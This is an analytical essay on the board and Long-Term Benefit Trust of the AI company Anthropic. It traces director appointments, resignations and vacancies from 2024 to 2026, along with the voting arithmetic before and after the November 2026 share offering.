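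Some outsiders had hoped for a different kind of director. *Anthropic Observations*, a commentary on Dylan Matthews's July 2023 Vox profile of Anthropic, passed on a suggestion that the board include someone openly pessimistic about the dangers of AI, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser had once run. The commentary itself proposed Jaan Tallinn, the Series A investor.

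The Trust had also lost some of its own expertise by the time it announced Kreps. The three remaining trustees were Shah, Kanika Bahl of the development nonprofit Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson, whom Anthropic had introduced as the interim head of Effective Ventures US, part of the effective altruism movement. One critic considered the two who had left, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, to be the Trust's AI safety experts, and thought it might be "quite concerning" if the Trust did not replace them with similar people and was also choosing directors from outside the field. Christiano left only in April, so he may have taken part in the search that led to Kreps.

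The choice looks less odd given Anthropic's argument that directors would feel accountable to the trustees, since that could be true of a director from any profession. An experienced chief executive was also unlikely to alarm investors or customers six months after the crisis at OpenAI. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, named stability as a key aim but still thought that something like Sam Altman's firing could happen at Anthropic. Shah did not say whether such worries influenced the trustees.

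### How late the appointment was

The Trust had planned to act in September 2023, but Kreps joined about eight months later. In the Vox profile, which *Anthropic Observations* quotes at length, Matthews gave a looser date, writing that the Trust would elect "a fifth member of the board this fall". Kreps's appointment was more than five months late even by that date.

Anthropic's public statements in the meantime made the delay hard to notice. About two weeks after the OpenAI crisis, a spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "elects a subset of the board (presently one of five seats)". The Trust had the right to elect one director but had not yet done so, and a reader could easily have concluded that it had.

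In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to say whether and when the Trust had elected anyone. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment soon afterward. One commentator was about 75% confident that Anthropic had missed its schedule and timed the announcement to head off bad publicity from the post, but guessed that the appointment had been in preparation for a while. Others attributed the timing to coincidence or to the TIME article, which appeared a day after the announcement and drew on interviews with Dario Amodei and Brian Israel. The article seems the better explanation. The post might have moved the announcement by a few days, but finding a director normally takes much longer.

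Anthropic gave no reason for the delay when it announced Kreps. All five original trustees were in place until Matheny left in December, so a shortage of trustees cannot explain why the Trust did not appoint a director in the autumn of 2023. A shortage may have slowed the search after that.

The Trust's pace came up again in an online discussion after the board had grown to five members. One participant replied to critics that the trustees had no deadline for appointing anyone. This participant thought critics were counting from the first day the Trust could legally act, and that a few months was a reasonable time to find the right person. Another pointed out that a board's preferred candidate may first have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out a quiet period after a government job.

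Both points are a fair defense of the trustees' legal position, but they do less to excuse the missed date for the first appointment. Anthropic had given Matthews an early look at the new structure, so the autumn date probably came from the company, not from critics reading the charter. The Trust broke no known rule, but it missed a target that Anthropic had apparently set in public.

### Why Muehlhauser left

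Anthropic said only that Muehlhauser had decided to leave to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #69* in June 2024 that Muehlhauser said he resigned because his board seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy.

Such a conflict could easily arise over a bill like SB 1047, which California legislators were considering in June 2024 and which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Anyone who funded groups working on such a bill while sitting on Anthropic's board would have owed loyalty to a company that the bill was meant to regulate. Stockholders could have asked whether the director's grants harmed Anthropic, and competitors could have asked whether they helped it. Muehlhauser is not known to have mentioned this bill or any other.

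Mowshowitz did not accept that this was a conflict. He wrote that something might be very wrong at Anthropic if a director could not also advocate strong regulation, or if the company thought that doing so looked bad. He allowed that there might be a "behind the scenes" story but said that outsiders had to be skeptical. He also thought that Muehlhauser had plausibly kept the wrong job. Mowshowitz considered the Anthropic seat more important than the work at Open Philanthropy, even though most directors give a board only a small part of their time.

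A reader who agreed with him argued that Open Philanthropy seemed to fund very few practical policy efforts, and that most of those pursued things Anthropic also supported, such as research into testing AI models and more money for NIST, the American standards agency. The reader added that Open Philanthropy's approach to policy did not seem to change much when Muehlhauser left the board, and that if he could not do both jobs, it could fairly easily have found someone with similar beliefs to take over the grantmaking.

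The overlap between the two organizations' policies does not remove the conflict, though, and might even have made it more awkward, since grants for causes that Anthropic favors are the most likely to look like lobbying on its behalf. Muehlhauser also could not easily have sat out the affected discussions, as directors with a conflict often do, because AI policy was his whole job and affected much of what Anthropic did.

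Matheny's departure from the Trust, also over possible conflicts of interest, makes the explanation more believable. Within six months, two people whose employers worked on AI policy gave up roles in Anthropic's governance for much the same reason. This suggests that the two kinds of work are generally hard to combine, though it does not rule out a private disagreement in Muehlhauser's case.

Other observers saw nothing suspicious in the resignation but regretted what followed. One fully believed Anthropic's statement that the resignation was unrelated to Kreps's arrival, but wished a safety-focused director had replaced Muehlhauser. This observer guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted to distance itself from Anthropic, and thought simply giving up a board seat was a bad way to do it.

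### Whether Kreps replaced Muehlhauser

One early reader of the announcement complained that Anthropic had promised a fifth director but had instead replaced Luke Muehlhauser with Jay Kreps. The number of directors did stay the same, but Kreps probably did not take Muehlhauser's seat.

Two seats can be told apart by which shareholders had the right to fill each one. Matthews wrote in Vox that Muehlhauser represented the Series A shareholders, so they are the group most likely to have elected him. Under the plan Matthews described, the Trust would first add a fifth member to the board and later take over Muehlhauser's seat and Daniela Amodei's.

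On May 29, 2024, the Trust could elect only one director, and it had never used that right. Kreps must therefore have filled the fifth seat, which had been empty since 2023, unless Anthropic had changed the arrangement without telling anyone. Muehlhauser's seat still belonged to the Series A holders. The announcement fits this reading, since it introduced Muehlhauser's resignation with the word "separately". At least one person who had written that Kreps replaced Muehlhauser withdrew the claim after another observer explained the plan.

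Kreps did replace Muehlhauser in a looser sense, since a grantmaker who had spent years on the risks of advanced AI left the board and the head of a software company joined it. People who worried about losing safety expertise had a point about this change, even if they were mistaken about whose seat Kreps filled.

The board would have grown to five if Muehlhauser had stayed or the Series A holders had promptly replaced him. The holders had little reason to do so, because a successor elected in June would have held a seat that passed to the Trust in July, and the trustees could then have removed that person at any time. One commentator who had been puzzled that nobody replaced Muehlhauser reached the same conclusion after reading the dates in TIME.

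That explains only the first few weeks of the vacancy. From July the trustees could fill the seat themselves, but the board had no fifth member until May 2025, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

### The board in mid-2024

After the change, the board had five authorized seats and four sitting directors: two founders, one investor-elected director and one trust-elected director.

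| Director | Position | Who could fill the seat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic | Common stockholders (inferred) |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder of Anthropic | Common stockholders, until the Trust's third seat arose in November |
| Yasmin Razavi | General partner at Spark Capital | Series C and later preferred investors |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent | The Trust |
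| Empty, formerly Luke Muehlhauser | | Series A holders, until the Trust's second seat arose in July |

Anthropic later began listing its current directors and trustees on its website. This partly addressed AI Lab Watch's complaint, because outsiders no longer had to piece together the board's membership from separate announcements.

The Trust now had a director, but the founders' voting position had not changed. Kreps and Razavi could at most force a tie, as Muehlhauser and Razavi could have in 2023. When the Trust's plans first became public, *Anthropic Observations* had asked how easy it would be to find three directors who would vote together when the Amodeis had two votes and needed only one more. On a board of four, the Amodeis did not need a third vote if the chief executive already had his tie-breaking vote.

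## 2025 to April 2026: Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and a trust-elected majority

Luke Muehlhauser's resignation left one of the board's five seats empty for almost exactly a year, until the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. The board later grew to seven seats. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined in April. Anthropic then announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority.

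### Reed Hastings, May 2025

Anthropic announced Hastings's appointment on May 28, 2025. He had been chief executive of Netflix for more than 25 years and was still its chairman. The other boards he had served on included those of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025).

The case for Kreps a year earlier had been mostly commercial, but Anthropic put at least as much weight on Hastings's philanthropy as on his business experience. He had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for a research program on how AI will change work, relationships and education. He had also given hundreds of millions of dollars to charter school networks serving poor communities in the United States, and supported small farmers in East Africa and cheaper internet access in Rwanda. Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said the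 trustees had chosen Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with the problems AI causes for society. Hastings said Anthropic was very aware of AI's "economic, social, and safety challenges."

Hastings's arrival changed the voting more than Kreps's had. On the four-member board, the other two directors could at most tie with the Amodeis. With all five seats full, Kreps, Hastings and Razavi could outvote the Amodeis 3–2 if they agreed. The directors elected by the Trust, Kreps and Hastings, were still one vote short of a majority.

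### Chris Liddell, February 2026

Liddell joined on February 13, 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper before becoming deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination. In that job he helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory initiatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He also ran the American Technology Council, a White House body that worked to modernize the government's technology.

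Anthropic presented Liddell as someone who understood both government and very large organizations. Daniela Amodei said the company wanted his kind of judgment on the board as AI's impact on society grew. Liddell said his career had taught him that the governance of a transformative technology matters as much as the technology.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) pointed out that he had played a key role in taking General Motors public, a part of his record that Anthropic left out. That experience may have mattered, since Anthropic filed to sell its own shares to the public a little over eight months after he joined. Someone probably considered this when choosing him, but that is a guess.

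Anthropic also did not say who had appointed Liddell. It wrote only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, which is true of the board as a whole but does not show who appointed him.

### Vas Narasimhan, April 2026

Two months later, on April 14, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. He is a physician who worked early in his career on HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis programs in India, Africa and South America. He was the first pharmaceutical executive to join the board, according to *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026, Reuters).

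The reasons for Narasimhan's appointment concerned regulation and safety as well as scale. Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries, and she compared this with Anthropic's task of getting a powerful technology to people "safely and at scale." Narasimhan also shared Anthropic's expectation that AI would do a great deal of good in medicine.

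Shah said the Trust's role is to appoint directors who will make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission." He thought Narasimhan's career in "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly" gave him the right perspective.

The same announcement said that trust-elected directors made up a majority of the board. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) called Narasimhan's appointment the tipping point.

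### Who appointed Liddell

After April 14, the board had seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. A Trust-appointed majority required four directors. Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with appointing only three (Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan), so it must have been counting someone else as well.

Liddell is the obvious candidate for a Trust-elected seat. Dario Amodei and Razavi had joined before the Trust elected anyone, and nobody has suggested that the Trust controlled either of their seats. loops reached the same conclusion by elimination, assigning the two seats elected by common stockholders to the Amodeis and the investors' seat to Razavi.

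Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, first took the April announcement to mean that the Trust had appointed Liddell. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, guessed instead that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust-appointed director. He believed that her seat had passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it. Kingston found this more likely and corrected his comment.

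The elimination argument cannot refute this theory, because it depends on the assumption that Daniela Amodei held a common stockholders' seat. If she held one of the Trust's four seats instead, Liddell could have held the second common seat, and the totals would be the same.

The table shows, over time, how many of the sitting directors would count as the Trust's under each of the two theories.

| Date | Sitting directors | Trust's directors, counting Liddell | Trust's directors, counting Daniela Amodei instead |
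|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| May 28, 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| February 13, 2026 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| April 14, 2026 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

If Anthropic counted Daniela Amodei toward the Trust's majority, the Trust already had one when Hastings joined in May 2025. Anthropic would have had good reason to announce this, since people had often asked about it, but the company wrote only that the Trust "continues to build a board" with varied expertise. On that count, the majority would also have lapsed when Liddell arrived and returned two months later with Narasimhan, and Anthropic would have presented its return as new.

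The phrase "Trust-appointed directors" also fits Liddell better than it fits Daniela Amodei, who was on the board before the Trust had appointed anyone. At most, the trustees had chosen not to remove her.

The best evidence for the rival theory is the way Anthropic announced Liddell. It named the Trust as the appointing body for Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan and quoted Shah each time, but did neither for Liddell. That is odd if the Trust chose him, and no one has explained it. Still, that omission is weaker evidence than the fact that nobody mentioned a majority for nearly a year, so the Trust very probably appointed Liddell.

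### From five seats to seven

Hastings filled the last vacancy on the five-seat board, so Anthropic must have added at least one seat between his arrival in May 2025 and Liddell's in February 2026. It had added another before Narasimhan joined in April. It may well have created both at once, since a six-member board can have tied votes, but it did not mention the new seats in any of the three announcements.

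The best guide to how Anthropic divided the board seats is the allocation described by loops in October 2026, compared with the earlier plan for five seats.

| Who elects the directors | Five-seat plan after November 2024 | Seven seats in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 1 | 2 |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | 1 |
| The Trust | 3 | 4 |

The common stockholders and the Trust therefore gained one seat each. The investors still had one seat, so their share of the board fell from a fifth to a seventh.

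The three Trust-elected directors that Morley and colleagues had described were no longer a majority on a seven-member board, so the Trust needed a fourth to have one. The March 2025 charter still let the Trust elect only three, so Anthropic presumably amended it to add another. It is unknown whether Anthropic did this before Liddell joined or only before Narasimhan did.

If Stein-Perlman is right about what happened in November 2024, the expansion also let the Trust complete its majority without taking Daniela Amodei's seat, as it would have had to do on the five-seat board. Removing her would have been awkward because she was a co-founder and the company's president, and nobody had publicly accused her of doing the job badly. A second common seat let her stay as the common stockholders' director, which freed her previous seat. Together with the new fourth Trust seat, that gave the Trust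 two places to fill, which matches the appointments of Liddell and Narasimhan.

This is a reconstruction, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for wanting a larger board. For example, a company preparing to list its shares often needs more outside directors. But the reconstruction accounts for both the number of new seats and how Anthropic divided them.

From February to April, the Trust's directors held three of the six board seats. They could tie a vote against the Amodeis and Razavi, but the chief executive could then break the tie. Once Narasimhan joined, they could win 4–3, so the tie-breaking vote no longer mattered.

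The charter's older 61% clause may still have been in force in April 2026. If so, the Trust's four directors, who made up 57% of the seven-member board, needed a fifth vote or Razavi's consent for the matters the clause covered.

### How long the majority took

The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 and had done so by April 14, 2026, about 17 months later. The exact day in November is not public.

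The earlier appointments had been slow too. The Trust filled its first seat about a year after Anthropic created the Class T stock. Hastings joined ten or eleven months after the July 2024 date TIME gave for the Trust's second seat. If Liddell took the third seat, it went about 15 months without a director chosen by the Trust.

Anthropic still kept its 2023 promise of a trust-elected majority within four years. Trust-elected directors became a majority more than 13 months before the charter's final deadline in May 2027.

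The Trust therefore elected a majority of the board earlier than Anthropic had promised but later than it could have. The promise is the fair test of whether Anthropic kept its word. But the Trust had gained the right to fill a majority of the seats ahead of plan because Anthropic raised money faster than expected, and by Anthropic's own argument, faster growth made outside control more important. For someone who accepted that argument, 17 months was a long time to leave the power unused.

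One critic made roughly this case in 2025, some months after Hastings joined. The critic put much of the blame on the trustees and argued that they should treat governing Anthropic as their top priority, and preferably as a full-time job. The critic acknowledged that the trustees might have looked at the existing board and decided it was good enough.

A defender of the Trust thought this sort of complaint showed that people in AI safety knew little about ordinary corporate governance. Another participant, a former management consultant, doubted that the number of filled seats was a good way to judge a board. Boards often keep a list of people they could appoint in an emergency, so someone may be ready to fill an empty seat.

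That answer is decent for a company where an emergency would be obvious, but it works less well for the kind the Trust exists to handle. Trustees who wait for a crisis before appointing directors have to recognize it from outside the boardroom, and the new directors then have to learn the business during the crisis.

Most of the criticism of the delay fits the period from July 2024 to May 2025, when the board had an empty seat that the Trust could have filled at any time. After Hastings joined, there was no vacancy, and the trustees could have added a third director only by replacing a sitting one. Waiting for a bigger board was probably sensible, assuming they knew one was coming.

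Neither Anthropic nor the trustees explained the timing in any of the announcements. When two founding trustees left in January 2026, Shah told Anthropic that they had helped appoint Kreps and Hastings, but he didn't mention the appointments they had not made. Kingston noticed that even after April, Anthropic's main description of the Trust still used the future tense for its power to elect a majority.

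### Executives or safety experts

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, welcomed Hastings in *Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Shortform* for his deep business and philanthropic experience. The readers who replied were much less happy. One asked whether Hastings had ever said or written anything about AI causing a catastrophe or leaving humans without power, and complained that the announcement focused on job losses, which this reader thought nearly irrelevant to what Anthropic's board most needed to supervise. Another said that the Bowdoin gift was not for AI safety. A third argued that choosing directors is one of the few real powers the trustees have, and that anyone they choose should be considered a bad choice until there is good evidence otherwise.

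The appointments of Liddell and Narasimhan did not resolve these complaints. The Trust had chosen the heads of a data company, an entertainment company and a drug company, and very probably a former finance chief. None had made a career in AI safety. After reading Anthropic's draft prospectus in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he still thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

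The critics don't all want the same thing, but their case is strongest when it starts with how the board gets its information.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the board and the Trust receive the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and a quarterly report on how well the company is following its own rules. Someone has to judge whether management has drawn the right conclusions from them. The Amodeis were the only directors who had spent years working on AI, and the other directors were there to check their decisions. An outside director who cannot judge the technical evidence has to rely on management's explanation.

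The critics also doubt that the Trust's choices differ much from those investors would have made. Investors already like experienced executives. One reader guessed that the Trust appointed Hastings because he would look more predictable to them than the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman. If the Trust picks the same sort of person a venture capital firm would, it is hard to see how the Trust benefits the public.

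The trustees' expertise adds to the worry. Anthropic's draft prospectus puts AI safety first among the fields that trustees are supposed to know. Kingston listed three trustees after the spring of 2026: Shah, who comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger.

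On the other side, a director's job is to supervise the people in charge, and most of that work is not technical. Directors have to notice when a chief executive is avoiding a question and be confident enough to vote against them. People who have run large companies have experience both questioning executives and answering to a board. Anthropic already employed many safety researchers, but it had few people who had led an organization of the size it was becoming.

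Narasimhan is the best example for this side. A drug company must show regulators good evidence that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and sometimes abandons a product after spending heavily on it. Someone who has worked under those rules for years may be better at asking whether a new model is ready for release than a researcher who has never had to make such a decision. Critics could reply that he chaired the drug industry's main American trade group and still sits on its board, so he also knows how companies resist regulation.

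The AI safety field is small, and many of its members know the Amodeis or have worked with them, so safety specialists are not obviously more independent than the head of Novartis. Many also have jobs that conflict with a role at Anthropic. Muehlhauser, Matheny and Christiano all gave up their Anthropic roles because of other work in AI policy or government. Trustees who wanted directors likely to stay had some reason to look outside the field.

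Specialists can give technical advice without having a vote. The critic who complained about the delays suggested that the Trust hire full-time staff and that one of Anthropic's alignment researchers report directly to the trustees, ideally as the Trust's employee so that the company could not fire them. The critic also suggested keeping Anthropic's leaders out of the search for new directors until the Trust had decided, but admitted that this would have significant drawbacks.

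There is a good argument for each director the Trust chose, but a weaker one for filling all four of its seats with similar people. Three experienced executives could have provided most of what Shah and Daniela Amodei said they wanted, and the fourth seat could have gone to someone able to challenge Dario Amodei on the technical evidence.

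## May to October 2026: Kreps resigns and a seat stands empty

Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust chose, resigned in May 2026, a little over five weeks after Trust-elected directors became a majority of Anthropic's board. The Trust still had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but its directors now held three of the six occupied seats. Kreps's seat was still empty in October.

### Why Kreps left

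Kreps announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down "after two exciting years". The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, points to about May 22. This inferred date fits the other evidence. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart that The Information last updated on May 18, still listed him as a director. Anthropic had announced his appointment on May 29, 2024, so he served about a week less than two years.

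Kreps's reasons for resigning are unclear. In October, loops wrote that he had resigned "presumably due to a conflict of interest", but there is no public confirmation of this. The post by Kreps that loops links to probably doesn't name a conflict, since loops would not have had to presume one if it did.

The guess is plausible, since Luke Muehlhauser had left the board and Jason Matheny had left the Trust for similar reasons. But Kreps was already running the data company Confluent when he joined, and he still served for two years. If his job caused the conflict, something must have changed, either at Confluent or in what Anthropic was selling.

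The coming share offering is another possible reason, though only the timing supports it. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Directors of an American company that sells shares to the public can be personally liable for misleading statements in its prospectus, and board work takes more of their time. A director who already expected to leave soon had a reason to go before the process was far along.

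When Kreps resigned, the Trust lost its longest-serving appointee to the board. Of the three who remained, Reed Hastings had served for almost a year, Chris Liddell for 14 weeks and Vas Narasimhan for less than six weeks.

### How the votes changed

The table is based on the assumptions that the Trust chose Liddell, which it very probably did, and that directors vote in blocs, which they do not have to do.

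| | April 14 to about May 22 | After Kreps resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized seats | 7 | 7 |
| Seats the Trust could fill | 4 | 4 |
| Sitting directors | 7 | 6 |
| Sitting directors elected by the Trust | 4 | 3 |
| Trust's directors against all the others | Trust's directors win 4–3 | 3–3 tie, which the chief executive can usually break |
| Other directors the Amodeis needed to win a vote | 2 | Usually 1 |

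The charter gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an additional vote when the board is tied. Before Kreps resigned, the Trust's directors would have won a vote against all the other directors 4–3. After the resignation, the same vote would tie 3–3, and Amodei's additional vote would defeat the Trust's side 4–3.

On a full board, the Amodeis needed the votes of two of the other five directors to block a proposal. With six directors, they needed only one, either Yasmin Razavi or any of the three the Trust had elected. The Trust's directors had been able to pass a proposal on their own, but now they needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

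The Trust's directors still had one crude way to stop a vote, which was for all of them to stay away. Under Delaware's default rule, a valid meeting of this board required at least four directors, so the Amodeis and Razavi could not have held one without at least one of the Trust's directors. But directors who stayed away to keep the board from acting would have had trouble reconciling that with their duties to the company.

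### The tie-breaking rule in the September charter

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 to prepare for the share offering. According to loops, the amended charter kept the tie-breaking rule with the same two limits as in the March 2025 version. The chief executive has the extra vote only while he is also a director, and he loses it on any matter in which he has a conflict of interest. The first limit made no difference in 2026 because Dario Amodei held a board seat throughout. Daniela Amodei was the board's chairperson by late October, according to Anthropic's prospectus, but the rule does not give the chair an extra vote.

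The second limit matters most in a vote on whether to dismiss Amodei, because his conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking a tie. But the clause takes away only his extra vote, so if he still cast his ordinary one, a 3–3 split would leave him in his job. If he left the meeting, the Trust's three directors could outvote Daniela Amodei and Razavi 3–2. With Kreps on the board, the Trust's directors would have won either way.

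The limit may also have applied to part of the planning for the offering. Anthropic was reportedly preparing special voting shares for its founders. Amodei stood to gain voting power from them, so he arguably could not have used his extra vote to approve them, and the Trust's three directors could have blocked the plan if they all opposed it. He could have broken a tie on an ordinary business question, such as how much to spend on computing power. There is no sign that the board ever split this way.

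The vacancy did less to weaken the Trust's protection against changes to its own powers. Earlier versions of the charter required 75% of the board to approve any change to the provisions on Class T stock. If the September charter kept that rule, a change needed votes from five of the six sitting directors, or all six if the percentage was based on authorized seats. At least two of the Trust's directors would have had to agree.

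The September amendment made one change to the Class T stock, combining the Trust's 1,000 shares into a single share. This did not affect who elects the directors, because the Trust held the whole class before and after.

### Who could fill the seat

The Trust kept the right to fill Kreps's seat, so his resignation did not let the founders or investors choose his successor. Delaware's default rules also allow the remaining directors elected by a class of stock to fill a vacancy among that class's seats. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might therefore have been able to appoint someone, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws ruled it out.

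The formal election of a new director could have taken a day, because the Trust is the only holder of its class of stock and Delaware by default lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting. The trustees would first have had to agree on a person, under voting rules in a trust agreement that Anthropic has not published. The shareholders' voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict their choice.

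Finding the right person takes much longer. By October 7, when loops described the seat as vacant, about four and a half months had passed. That is not unusually slow for a board, and Muehlhauser's old seat had stood empty for a year. But the later vacancy mattered more to the Trust, because filling Kreps's seat would have restored its majority at once, while filling Muehlhauser's in 2024 would have given it only two of five directors.

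loops urged the Trust to "get on filling that vacant seat", in a footnote to a sentence about tied votes. The post does not develop the argument, but its account of the Trust's other rights helps to explain the concern. Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. loops presumes that the purpose of this notice is to let the Trust stop such an action through its directors. With three votes out of six, those directors could have objected to a transfer, but Amodei could have broken the tie in its favor if he had no conflict.

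The trustees could have responded to a notice by quickly appointing a fourth director, but they would have needed someone ready to start. The 2024 charter set a notice period of only five days for large sales of stock.

### The Trust's own vacancies

The Trust was also below full size when Kreps resigned, with apparently three of a possible five trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Ben Bernanke became the fourth in July.

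A few weeks later the Trust was back to three trustees. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reported on August 4 that Cuéllar was becoming Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, while the company faced a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Kreps's seat was vacant for more than two of those months, so one of the few people responsible for choosing an independent director was about to become an executive under that director's supervision. This sequence is awkward for a body whose value depends on its independence from management, though it does not show that he slowed the search or influenced it in the company's favor.

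On October 21, Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had joined the Trust. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defense and technology. He has spent his career judging technical evidence, though he is not an AI safety specialist. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as AI adviser to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In that job he had helped the faculty get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). After his appointment, only the trustee's place that Cuéllar had vacated remained open.

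The shortage partly excuses the empty board seat. Trustees choose new trustees as well as directors, and several had other demanding jobs. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Trustees also advise the company. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic expected him to contribute to its economic research, among other things.

Between May and October, the trustees completed two searches for new trustees but none for a director. They may have wanted a fuller Trust before making an important board appointment, which would be sensible, but the vacancy left the chief executive with the deciding vote in a tie while Anthropic prepared to go public. The trustees have not publicly explained their priorities.

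### Descriptions that missed the vacancy

Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust made the change in the board easy to overlook. In April, Anthropic correctly said that the Trust had appointed most of the directors, four out of seven. By the end of May this was no longer true, because the Trust had elected only three of the six remaining directors.

In its July announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic accurately said that the Trust had the authority to appoint board members but did not indicate that the Trust had an appointment to make. The Harvard Crimson wrote in October that the Trust had the authority to appoint a majority of the board, which was also accurate because the authority did not depend on how many people were serving.

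Two weeks after loops's post, Kahn referred in Fortune to Anthropic's "seven-person board" and wrote that the Trust could elect a growing share of it and "eventually a majority". The board had seven seats but only six directors when loops described it, and the Trust had held the right to elect a majority since November 2024. Kahn reported the Trust's two vacancies but not the one on the board.

The cover page of the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 doesn't show whether the Trust had found a successor, because its phrase "authorized members" includes empty seats.

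### Whether anyone replaced Kreps

Neither Anthropic nor the Trust is known to have announced a successor to Kreps as of early December 2026. *Announcements*, Anthropic's list of its own news, shows no new director between the filing of the prospectus and November 10, when the company began presenting the offering to investors.

The last direct statement that the seat was empty came from loops on October 7. Anthropic publicly named the Trust's choice when Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan joined, so it would probably have done the same for a fourth director, especially just before selling shares to the public. No such announcement is known, so the seat was probably still vacant when the offering took place. The management section of the prospectus is a better place to check, because American securities rules require a company to name all its directors there.

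## The board under the rules of the November 2026 share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Under the new rules, the Trust still elects four of the seven directors. The other three seats, which used to belong to two groups of stockholders, are now filled by a general vote that the co-founders control.

### Who elects each seat

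In October, loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the offering closed, with more interesting changes than those of September. The biggest was the creation of Class F stock. According to the registration statement Anthropic filed on October 26, the company would issue a single Class F share immediately before the closing to the Founder LLC, which the co-founders own. The share would carry 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Two people familiar with the plan had told The Information that it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

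The cover of the registration statement states that the Trust fills a majority of the authorized seats but does not give the number. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the Trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the same division.

The table assumes that every director kept the seat in which loops had placed them in October.

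| Seats | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Holders of voting common stock | General vote, 50.1% of it in the Class F share |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock | General vote, 50.1% of it in the Class F share |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust, with an extra approval step for one of the four seats |

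Zinner also says the Trust gained the right to a fourth seat in February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company. Liddell joined the board that month, so Anthropic seems to have enlarged the Trust's share of the board around the time he arrived, rather than when Narasimhan joined in April.

### Why public shareholders cannot defeat the founders' nominee

The Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes. The Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock that the public can buy, together have the other 49.9%. The Class F share's number of votes grows with the number of Class A shares to maintain this split.

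Suppose there are 1,000 votes, of which the Founder LLC has 501 and the Class A holders have 499. If the founders back one candidate for a seat and every Class A holder backs a rival, the founders' candidate wins 501–499, the closest result possible. If the Class A holders cast only 80% of their votes, the founders win by 501 to about 399. Selling more Class A shares to the public doesn't help the rival, because the founders' votes increase in proportion.

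The Class A holders would never all vote against the founders, because the founders hold Class A shares too. Each of the seven owns about 240 million, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 1.68 billion, more than Anthropic sold in its public offering. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and the underwriters' option to buy more had brought the total to 1.127 billion when it announced the closing (Anthropic, 2026).

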